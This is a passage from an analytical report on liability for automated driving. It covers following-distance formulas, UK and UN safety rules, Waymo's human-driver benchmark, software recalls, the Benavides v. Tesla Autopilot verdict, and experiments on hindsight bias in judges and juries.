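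The assumption about the front car's braking matters too. If the rear car keeps the 24-metre gap but the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car will, in the worst case, hit it at about 13 mph. An engineer could avoid this by assuming that the front car can stop instantly. With the rear car braking at 4 m/s², the safe gap would then be 68 metres, and other drivers would constantly cut into it.

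Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters. They prove that a car obeying the rule will never run into the one in front if the assumptions hold. The proof does not show that the assumptions are reasonable, and after a crash a jury would have to decide whether 8 m/s² was a sensible limit.

Regulators have occasionally set a minimum following distance directly. Regulation 157, which UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe) describes as its first regulatory step on automated driving, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. The original 2020 version required a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. At that speed, the RSS formula gives 33 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 19 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². An engineer could defend either distance as reasonable, but only the 33-metre gap would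 have met the regulation's minimum.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

More often, governments have compared the software with a human driver instead of setting numerical standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British courts already use a similar test for careless driving, which means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

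The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, set the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows. The department reasons that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

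The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, as evidence that software can already drive more safely than average drivers. Over 56.7 million miles to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The result comes from one company on American roads, and it does not show how the cars compare with careful drivers. It also somewhat weakens the department's case for the lower standard, because a company that beats average drivers by so much might be able to meet a stricter one.

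The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and keeping "safe margins" suited to the road and weather, but none contains a number. Some people had suggested a target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that trials in Britain are too small to produce enough data, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

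Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument about deaths. They put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours, or one every 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. Software exactly that dangerous would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering 30 million miles without one. Injuries and insurance claims are much more common than deaths, so a large fleet can produce useful figures on them sooner. A numerical target for injuries may therefore become practical, but only after the cars are on the road.

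For now, Britain will probably rely on something closer to a driving test. The agency that tests human drivers has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework for software. The Dutch authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, where the benchmark would be a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But software can pass a test without the general skill that a person who passes has usually acquired, and then fail in a situation that would trouble no human driver.

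A wider range of groups took part than usually sits on a technical committee. An earlier call for evidence received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, according to the Department for Transport's summary. These included 11 safety and road-user groups, 9 insurers and 7 vehicle or technology companies, but no universities or disability groups. Some respondents objected that the plans relied too heavily on safety cases written by the manufacturers.

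### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of governments object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a formal notice dated 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but this cannot be right for Regulation 185.

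A manufacturer will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible tests, a data recorder and a way to monitor its cars after release. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions. They exclude driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, the system in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A safety case will no longer be voluntary in countries that apply the regulation, but manufacturers won't have to follow UL 4600 to write one.

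The software must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this as a general concept and lets the manufacturer explain how it has applied the concept. The manufacturer may compare its software with a model of a human driver, assess a list of behaviours, or combine the two, and the guidance favours none of these approaches. The manufacturer therefore largely chooses the driver its software will be compared with, and the approval authority has to decide whether that choice was a good one. The code for autonomous ships leaves national authorities with much the same decision.

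The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), American carmakers' trade association, supported adopting the global regulation but told NHTSA that the human benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria". It also objected to a rule that the software "shall not cause collisions", arguing that no system can prevent every crash because sensors have limits and other people are unpredictable. It wanted regulators to prohibit unreasonable risk instead.

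The Alliance has a point about the benchmark. Federal standards must be objective because manufacturers certify their own compliance, and a company cannot certify that its software is careful unless someone has defined "careful". But "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure. The Alliance also opposed detailed rules on companies' internal processes, and the objective tests it would prefer do not exist yet. If NHTSA accepted all of its objections, American companies would have hardly any binding rules to follow until those tests were developed.

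NHTSA has not yet adopted the regulation. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement are expected to start incorporating a new global regulation into national law or explain why they can't. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. China is moving faster. Its representative told a UN meeting in January that a Chinese regulation would build on the draft with more detailed requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

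### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has built the kind of human driver model that the UN guidance allows. It calls the model NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs its software and the model through the same simulated emergencies, each started by another road user, and compares how many collisions and injuries result.

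The result depends heavily on how quickly the model driver responds. Researchers estimated this from real drivers who were watching the road, and found that people respond faster when a danger becomes obvious quickly. Waymo can make the model slower or faster, which is roughly like choosing a less or more alert section of the population. It uses a faster model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles, so its software must meet a stricter test when the other person is more vulnerable.

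Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), and the model driver can brake at 8 m/s². A model driver with a response time of 0.7 seconds stops more than 3 metres short of the pedestrian, but one with a response time of 1.2 seconds hits the pedestrian at 18 mph. If Waymo's software hit the pedestrian at 10 mph, it would do worse than the first driver and better than the second, so whether the company can call its software careful depends on a half-second difference in the assumed response time.

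In 2022 Waymo reported using the model to study fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reconstructed the crashes in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond with either the model driver or its own software. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and the software avoided 75 per cent.

The company has also used it to defend how one of its cars behaved in a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

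If the model is accurate, the software reacted better than a careful person would have. But the comparison starts from the speed the software had already chosen. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time, with a parked vehicle blocking the view, might have been going more slowly, and a car at 12 mph needs about half the braking distance of a car at 17 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school and the children nearby. A court would probably consider this too, and it can't be determined from Waymo's figure.

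### In planners and tests

In a driving system with a separate planner, engineers can use RSS to check every manoeuvre. The software continually calculates the safe gap to each nearby car. When a gap becomes too short, the software must react within the response time, half a second in the earlier example, and then brake at least as hard as the engineer assumed until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If several cars are close, it calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these rules, including for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, which share responsibility for avoiding a crash.

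In many newer systems, a single AI model takes in the camera images and decides how to drive, without a separate planner. Developers can still check its decisions against a formula, but they may struggle to explain them. Japan raised this problem at a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and warned that it is difficult to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Both difficulties could make it harder for an injured person to prove causation in court.

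Similar judgements affect simulation tests. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses the RSS gap to decide when a simulated car is in danger, and assigns responsibility for a collision to whichever party failed to respond properly. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests how AI driving models react to hazards inserted into their path and counts the collisions for which they were at fault. It classes a collision as unavoidable if steady braking of up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented it, so assuming weaker brakes would excuse more collisions. When the hazard was half a second ahead, 22 per cent of cases in one dataset and 28 per cent in the other were classed as unavoidable.

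Simulations can also become inaccurate when the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers in ways nobody has modelled. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. The Alliance complained that these requirements extend even to the qualifications of the staff who run the simulations.

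Following distance is also useful for monitoring cars after release. The European Commission told the same UN working group about a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, following distance alone was enough to identify the crash about 88 per cent of the time. A regulator could therefore check whether a fleet follows too closely without waiting for it to have many accidents.

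### Recalls

Recalls can change driving software much faster than a new standard or a verdict. Under American law, a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if they meet every federal standard. NHTSA does not have to show that the company departed from UL 4600 or any other voluntary standard. Manufacturers usually fix faulty software with an update, which can reach a whole fleet within days.

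In March 2023, a Cruise driverless car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at low speed. The software had been tracking the front half of the bus. When the rear half blocked its view, the software kept predicting the whole bus's movement from the front half, so the car braked too late. No component had failed, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. The RSS formula would not have helped, because it depends on accurate data about what the vehicle in front is doing. Cruise updated its software and recalled 300 cars.

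Tesla deliberately let its test version of Full Self-Driving roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody nearby. Many human drivers do the same, and Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. But traffic law requires a full stop and, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice was no excuse. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the feature.

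In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. State laws already forbid this, so the software was clearly wrong even without a model of a careful driver. A recall of cars that leave 24 metres instead of 43 behind the vehicle ahead would be much harder to justify, because most states only forbid following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent".

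## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury judges a driver-assistance system

In 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on killed a woman standing beside a parked car. No federal standard at the time set how closely a driver-assistance system had to monitor its driver, or on which roads a driver could switch it on, so a Miami jury had to judge Tesla's choices on both in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, the jurors found Tesla one-third at fault and awarded $243 million against it. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

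Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusted to the vehicle in front. SAE classes this as Level 2, meaning the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

### The crash

Judge Beth Bloom described the crash in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), her ruling on which claims and experts the jury would hear. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving about 100 miles home from Boca Raton to Key Largo. He had Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. The system limited its own speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

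The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee's car went straight across and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later accepted that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Its next alert was visual and came 1.65 seconds before the impact, when Autopilot shut itself off.

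### The claims against the design

The first design theory concerned Autopilot's operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which Tesla had designed it to work. Tesla told owners in the manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider, but McGee could still switch Autosteer on there. The plaintiffs' experts, the forensic engineer Alan Moore and the AI safety specialist Mary Cummings, argued that Tesla should have used the car's location to prevent this, a technique called geofencing. The car already identified the class of road it was on and limited its speed accordingly. Tesla also prevented drivers from using Autosteer when a seatbelt was unfastened or the headlights were off.

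The second theory was that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly. The car measured attention by the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. After three warnings it recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but a driver could start a new drive by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and on average he restarted Autopilot within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered another.

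Moore thought a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that McGee's strikeouts would then have come at different times, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom called the objection persuasive but left it to the jury. She reasoned that McGee would either have paid more attention to avoid a suspension or have carried on as before and probably lost Autopilot.

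Tesla also pointed out that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so a quicker hands-off warning would have made no difference. Cummings saw this as the defect. McGee was holding the wheel while he looked for his phone, and a camera pointed at his face could have detected that.

The plaintiffs' third design theory was that the car should have warned McGee or braked for what it had detected. The car detected the stop sign about 61 metres ahead, and Tesla's reconstruction puts the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign. At 62 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, so the car could have stopped before reaching the Tahoe if it had started braking within two seconds of detecting the sign.

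In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that the software that detected these things only gathered data for future features and could not control the car. Emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, because reacting to objects off the road would have caused dangerous false alarms. Tesla's expert had tested cars from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, and the company argued that no 2019 model could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed.

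This was probably the plaintiffs' weakest theory, but it reached the jury because Florida allows the consumer-expectations test. However, Bloom rejected a claim that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, because nothing suggested that McGee's Autopilot differed from the design Tesla intended.

### Standards, recommendations and advertising

Tesla's main argument from standards was that SAE's guidance let the driver of a Level 2 car decide when to use its features. Neither SAE nor ISO recommended geofencing. Bloom replied that under Florida law, compliance with industry standards is "merely evidence" that a product is not defective. This fits the pattern Hurwitz and Lu found. She also noted that, according to the SAE document, only a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere, has no limits on its design domain.

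Tesla's argument from custom was stronger. By its count, more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing and only four had driver-monitoring cameras. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, though, some of the industry had already taken the precaution. Tesla answered that the Cadillac was a poor comparison because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter limits. That is a fair reason not to treat the Cadillac as the industry's standard, but the car still showed that geofencing was feasible.

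A government recommendation probably hurt Tesla more than any standard did. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. It says that NHTSA, which does make rules, later rejected the recommendations. Bloom still treated the first, on geofencing, as evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, which helped persuade her to let the jury consider punitive damages.

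She also relied on Tesla's public statements. In a 2016 advertisement, the company claimed the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That year its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar should detect anything dense in the car's path, even an alien spaceship, and make the car brake. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that Autopilot would have to check for hands on the wheel "for at least six months or something like that".

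There was no evidence that McGee had seen the advertisement or heard Musk's claims. The victims had not relied on them either, so Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation. The statements were still relevant to whether an ordinary buyer would realise that relying on Autopilot was dangerous. McGee testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) wrongly thought that the car could drive itself.

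Tesla had given many warnings. The manual's warnings seemed clear to Bloom, but McGee had not read them, and Cummings testified that they were hard to find on the car's touchscreen. The messages on the display told drivers to pay attention but did not mention that inattention could kill someone. Bloom therefore left the failure-to-warn claim to the jury as well.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Judges have disagreed about whether Tesla's conduct met that standard. In 2023, a state judge found "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect*, 2023). Kuntz (2025), writing for a Florida appeals court in the same case, *Tesla v. Banner*, reversed the decision to allow punitive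 damages. The appeals court considered Autopilot state of the art and compliant with every industry and regulatory standard. Bloom declined to follow that ruling because she had more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed only its share of the compensatory damages, which came to $23.1 million of the $70 million the jury set for Angulo's losses and $19.5 million for Benavides' estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The company had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*.

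The victims were bystanders. This mattered because, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault could not have collected anything in most states. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a brief supporting the company, joined by the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the three attorneys general wanted the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the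 compensatory damages.

That cap could reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million, because three times the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensation is about $128 million. But if the court applied the cap to the plaintiffs' full losses, before dividing them by fault, the $200 million punitive award would be well within it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

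### Was the driver alone to blame?

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He knew the junction, and he was telling the car to go by pressing the accelerator. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Moore and Cummings conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in an ordinary car.

The plaintiffs answered that an accident can have more than one cause, and that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. In their view, Autopilot made drivers complacent, so McGee's inattention was a predictable result of the design. NHTSA had similarly found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep Tesla drivers attentive.

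The evidence on McGee himself is weaker. Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Still, a driver without Autosteer who looks at the floor at 62 mph will probably soon drift out of the lane, so most people would hesitate to try it. According to the vehicle's logs, Tesla's system had also repeatedly recorded McGee's inattention and kept letting him turn Autopilot back on. That seems enough to make Tesla partly responsible, although another jury could reasonably have chosen a much smaller share than a third.

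Tesla argues more broadly that such verdicts will lead to more deaths. Any safety feature, even a seatbelt, may encourage a few people to take risks while protecting many others, and companies that expect to pay damages for reckless users may leave the feature out. Geofencing would also have stopped careful drivers from using Autopilot on some roads and reduced the data Tesla collected to improve it.

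This is a reasonable objection to the braking theory. A company that fears liability for failing to act on everything its cameras detect might make them detect less. The objection is much less convincing about strikeouts, because Tesla could have suspended drivers like McGee without restricting attentive ones. The slowdown that Galasso and Luo found in medical devices was also temporary.

Tesla's supporters, including the technology trade association NetChoice, also argue in a brief that the award rests on today's industry standards instead of those of 2019. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. But geofencing and driver-facing cameras were both on sale in 2019, and the NTSB had made its recommendations before Tesla built McGee's car. The criticism again applies best to emergency braking.

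### What an engineer could take from the verdict

The jury did not explain its decision, so nobody else knows which design change would have satisfied it. The jurors may have thought that Autopilot should not have worked on Card Sound Road, that the car should have monitored McGee's eyes or suspended his use of Autopilot for a week, or that the warnings were inadequate. The 33 per cent figure divides responsibility between Tesla and McGee without identifying what Tesla did wrong. This uncertainty strengthens Tesla's argument about deterrence, since a company that does not know which feature made it liable may hold back several.

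Bloom's order is more useful to an engineer because she gave reasons, although she decided only that a jury could find for the plaintiffs. A company that tells customers not to use a system in certain places, and can detect when they do, should block that use or have a good reason for allowing it. It should measure attention as directly as it can, because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is looking at the road. If its logs show the same person misusing the system 23 times, it should respond more firmly than it did the first time. If it rejects an investigator's recommendation, it should record why.

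None of this establishes how long a driver can look away before the car should sound an alarm. At 62 mph, a car travels 55 metres in two seconds and 139 metres in five. A camera system that sounds an alarm after two seconds rather than five will catch more drivers like McGee, but it will also annoy people who are checking a mirror or the navigation screen, and they may learn to ignore it. The company still has to choose the threshold, and another jury may disagree with its choice.

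WSHB, a law firm that defends manufacturers, advises companies to treat advertisements and public statements as potential trial exhibits. This matters to engineers as well as marketers, because a boast about what the car can do may raise the level of safety a jury expects from it.

### What Tesla changed

Regulators prompted the clearest changes. Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023, after NHTSA had found Autopilot's controls on driver attention too weak for how much the system could do. Cummings thought the recall remedy would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash by suspending McGee from Autopilot that day. Tesla did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. After 20 more crashes, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

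By the time of Bloom's order, Tesla had adopted a one-week suspension, which weakened its defence. The company argued that there was no evidence a week's suspension would change drivers' behaviour, but Bloom replied that Tesla would hardly have introduced one without considering the safety benefit.

Tesla changed the name because of a case in California. In December 2025, an administrative judge there ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in marketing was misleading and broke state law. In February 2026, according to Electrek, Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales in the state by agreeing to drop the name. It has also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

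It is harder to credit the lawsuits with any of this. The Benavides family sued in 2021, so the case may have added to the pressure on Tesla before the recall, but no public evidence shows that it did. Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot cases. That shows the company takes juries more seriously, but it has not announced any design change in response to the verdict.

### The Florida bill

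While Tesla was challenging the verdict, Florida state senator Tom Leek tried to change the law for future cases. His Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. The bill stalled in the judiciary committee on 13 March 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage. Leek could reintroduce it in a later session.

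The Southern Group, one of the firms that represents Tesla in Florida's capital, recently began lobbying for the company specifically on liability for driver-assistance systems. A political committee linked to that firm gave $25,000 to Attorney General Uthmeier's fundraising committee about three weeks before he filed the brief supporting Tesla. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first reported the timing, cautioned that the Southern Group has many clients and that nobody can show the donation was connected to Tesla.

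It is also unclear whether Tesla helped write the bill. But the lobbying shows that a company can try to influence the rules courts apply, as well as those committees write. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award in *Benavides*, so a law restricting them could save a carmaker far more than winning an argument about its share of the fault.

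## Experiments on hindsight in judges and juries

The jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* decided in 2025 whether a car on the road in 2019 had been reasonably safe, and they already knew that someone had died. In most negligence trials, jurors must likewise judge a company by what it knew or should have known beforehand, though they hear the case only because something went wrong. Roese and Vohs (2012) list negligence, product liability and medical malpractice among the areas of law where hindsight bias has important consequences. Psychologists have tested whether people can set a known outcome aside, and most of the evidence suggests that they can't completely.

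### The flood experiment

The best-known experiment on hindsight in negligence cases is Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They played each of 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed a bridge operator only while boats were using the river, which usually froze in winter. Ice or debris jammed under the bridge could cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city therefore needed a winter operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

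One group of 25 students attended a planning hearing before the first winter and decided whether to hire the operator. A second group of 26 heard a trial. The city had not hired anyone, a barge had got stuck under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. These students decided whether a flood had been likely enough, on the information available at the time, to justify hiring an operator.

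The same actors gave practically the same evidence in both versions. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired one remembered four or five cases in 40 years.

At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of the 26 (57.7 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring the operator.

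A third group of 25 heard the trial with added warnings. The judge asked them at the start to consider how events might have turned out differently, and reminded them at the end that hindsight is always 20/20. The city's lawyer invited them to imagine a winter without a flood, with the operator sitting in a booth for nothing. The warnings made almost no difference. Fourteen of the 25 (56 per cent) still found the city liable.

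The students at the hearing probably had the better answer. Five dangerous years in 60 is about 8 per cent a year, which is already below the threshold, and a flood would usually also have required something to jam under the bridge. But the records came from before the bridge was built, and the bridge might have turned an ordinary thaw into a flood, so the right figure is uncertain.

The experiment was also small, so although the measured gap between the hearing and the two trial groups was 33 percentage points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54. The students did not deliberate as a jury, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that this last point would make little practical difference to defendants, who would still find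 at trial that a reasonable decision had become hard to defend.

### How large is the effect?

Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, reported that three other studies had reproduced the flood result. He also wrote that every published test of hindsight bias had found it, but some later tests have not.

Two reviews have combined the results of many experiments, most of them outside the law. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it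 a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't.

An effect of that size can change many verdicts if people's estimates are close to the legal threshold. If the flood experiment had produced one that size, and the students' opinions followed a bell curve, the share favouring the operator would have risen from 24 per cent to about 38 per cent instead of 57. So the flood experiment may exaggerate the usual effect, but even 14 extra jurors in every 100 would matter a good deal to a defendant.

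In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were told how the war ended thought they would have given that ending a higher probability than students who were not told gave it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, with 431 Brazilians, found a pooled effect of only 0.12. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the team behind the successful replication also repeated a related 1977 experiment, this time with 608 people, and found an effect of 0.40.

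The failures are a reason to doubt that the effect is as universal as Rachlinski thought. They are weaker evidence about negligence, because guessing the result of an obscure war is very different from deciding whether a city should have hired someone.

### Sitting judges

Judges have more practice than students at ignoring information. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 165 judges a description of a real appeal. A prisoner had sued over his medical care, and the trial court had dismissed the case and barred him from filing more claims without permission. The researchers told each judge one of three outcomes of the appeal, chosen at random, and then asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand.

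Among judges who heard that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5 per cent said they would have expected this result, compared with 27.8 and 40.4 per cent in the two groups that heard a different result. Across the three groups, the shares choosing the result they had heard added up to 172 per cent. If knowing the result had no influence, the groups would have given similar answers and the total would have been about 100 per cent.

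That experiment asked for a prediction. When the same researchers asked judges for a ruling, as a court case would, the bias disappeared. Judges had to decide whether a police officer had sufficient grounds to search the boot of a car. Of those deciding before the search, 23.9 per cent would have issued a warrant. Of those who knew that the officer had found drugs and a murder weapon, 27.7 per cent would have admitted the evidence, which is not a significant difference. The researchers suspect that the detailed case law on searches made judges work through the rules instead of relying on intuition about how likely the officer was to find drugs. If so, a detailed technical standard might help judges in a similar way, because "reasonable care" alone gives them far fewer rules to apply.

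Findings on hindsight bias in negligence judgments are mixed. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan concluded in 2016 that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The economist Kip Viscusi found little sign of the bias among judges at a law-and-economics conference, but those who attend such conferences may be unusually comfortable with probabilities. Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie also used experiments on hindsight to argue for changing how juries award punitive damages. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, replied that the research did not justify the change.

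### When an accident is real evidence

In the Hand formula example, a company omitted a $3 million safeguard against a $10 million accident. The omission was reasonable if a juror estimated the probability of the accident at 0.1 but negligent if the juror estimated it at 0.4, even though the company had made the same decision with the same information.

Another juror might accept the 0.1 and still condemn the company because someone got hurt, so persuading this juror that the accident had been unlikely would achieve nothing. This juror shows outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more favourably if it succeeded than if it failed. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reproduced the bias in a larger version of a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants.

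The flood experiment may have involved both biases. Students who found the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8 per cent on average, close to the 15.9 per cent average among students at the hearing who wanted an operator. Students who decided the other way put it at about 7 per cent in both settings. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some students may have first decided whether the city was liable and then picked a number on the matching side of 10 per cent.

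It can also be rational to learn something from an accident. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, complains that legal scholars have not properly separated such learning from hindsight bias. Suppose that five out of six AI models of a certain kind have a 0.04 chance of causing the $10 million accident and the sixth, a dangerous one, has a 0.4 chance. The average is 0.1. Dangerous models will cause two-thirds of the accidents, so after an accident, the chance that this company's model was dangerous rises from one-sixth to two-thirds.

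Whether that should count against the company depends on what it could have known. If no test could have told the two kinds apart, the right probability for judging its decision is still 0.1. But if the company's own tests would have shown which kind it had, the accident makes it two-thirds likely that the company knew, or should have known, that the risk was 0.4. Its test records would be better evidence of this than the accident.

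Guthrie and colleagues found that many judges too readily infer carelessness from an accident. They asked judges how likely it was that carelessness had caused a barrel at a warehouse to fall and injure a passer-by. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. Carelessly secured barrels broke loose 90 per cent of the time, and properly secured ones 1 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 would fall because of carelessness and 999 would fall despite proper care, which makes the probability of carelessness about 8 per cent. About 40 per cent of the judges put it above 75 per cent, and a similar share chose the range that included the correct answer.

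### Remedies at trial

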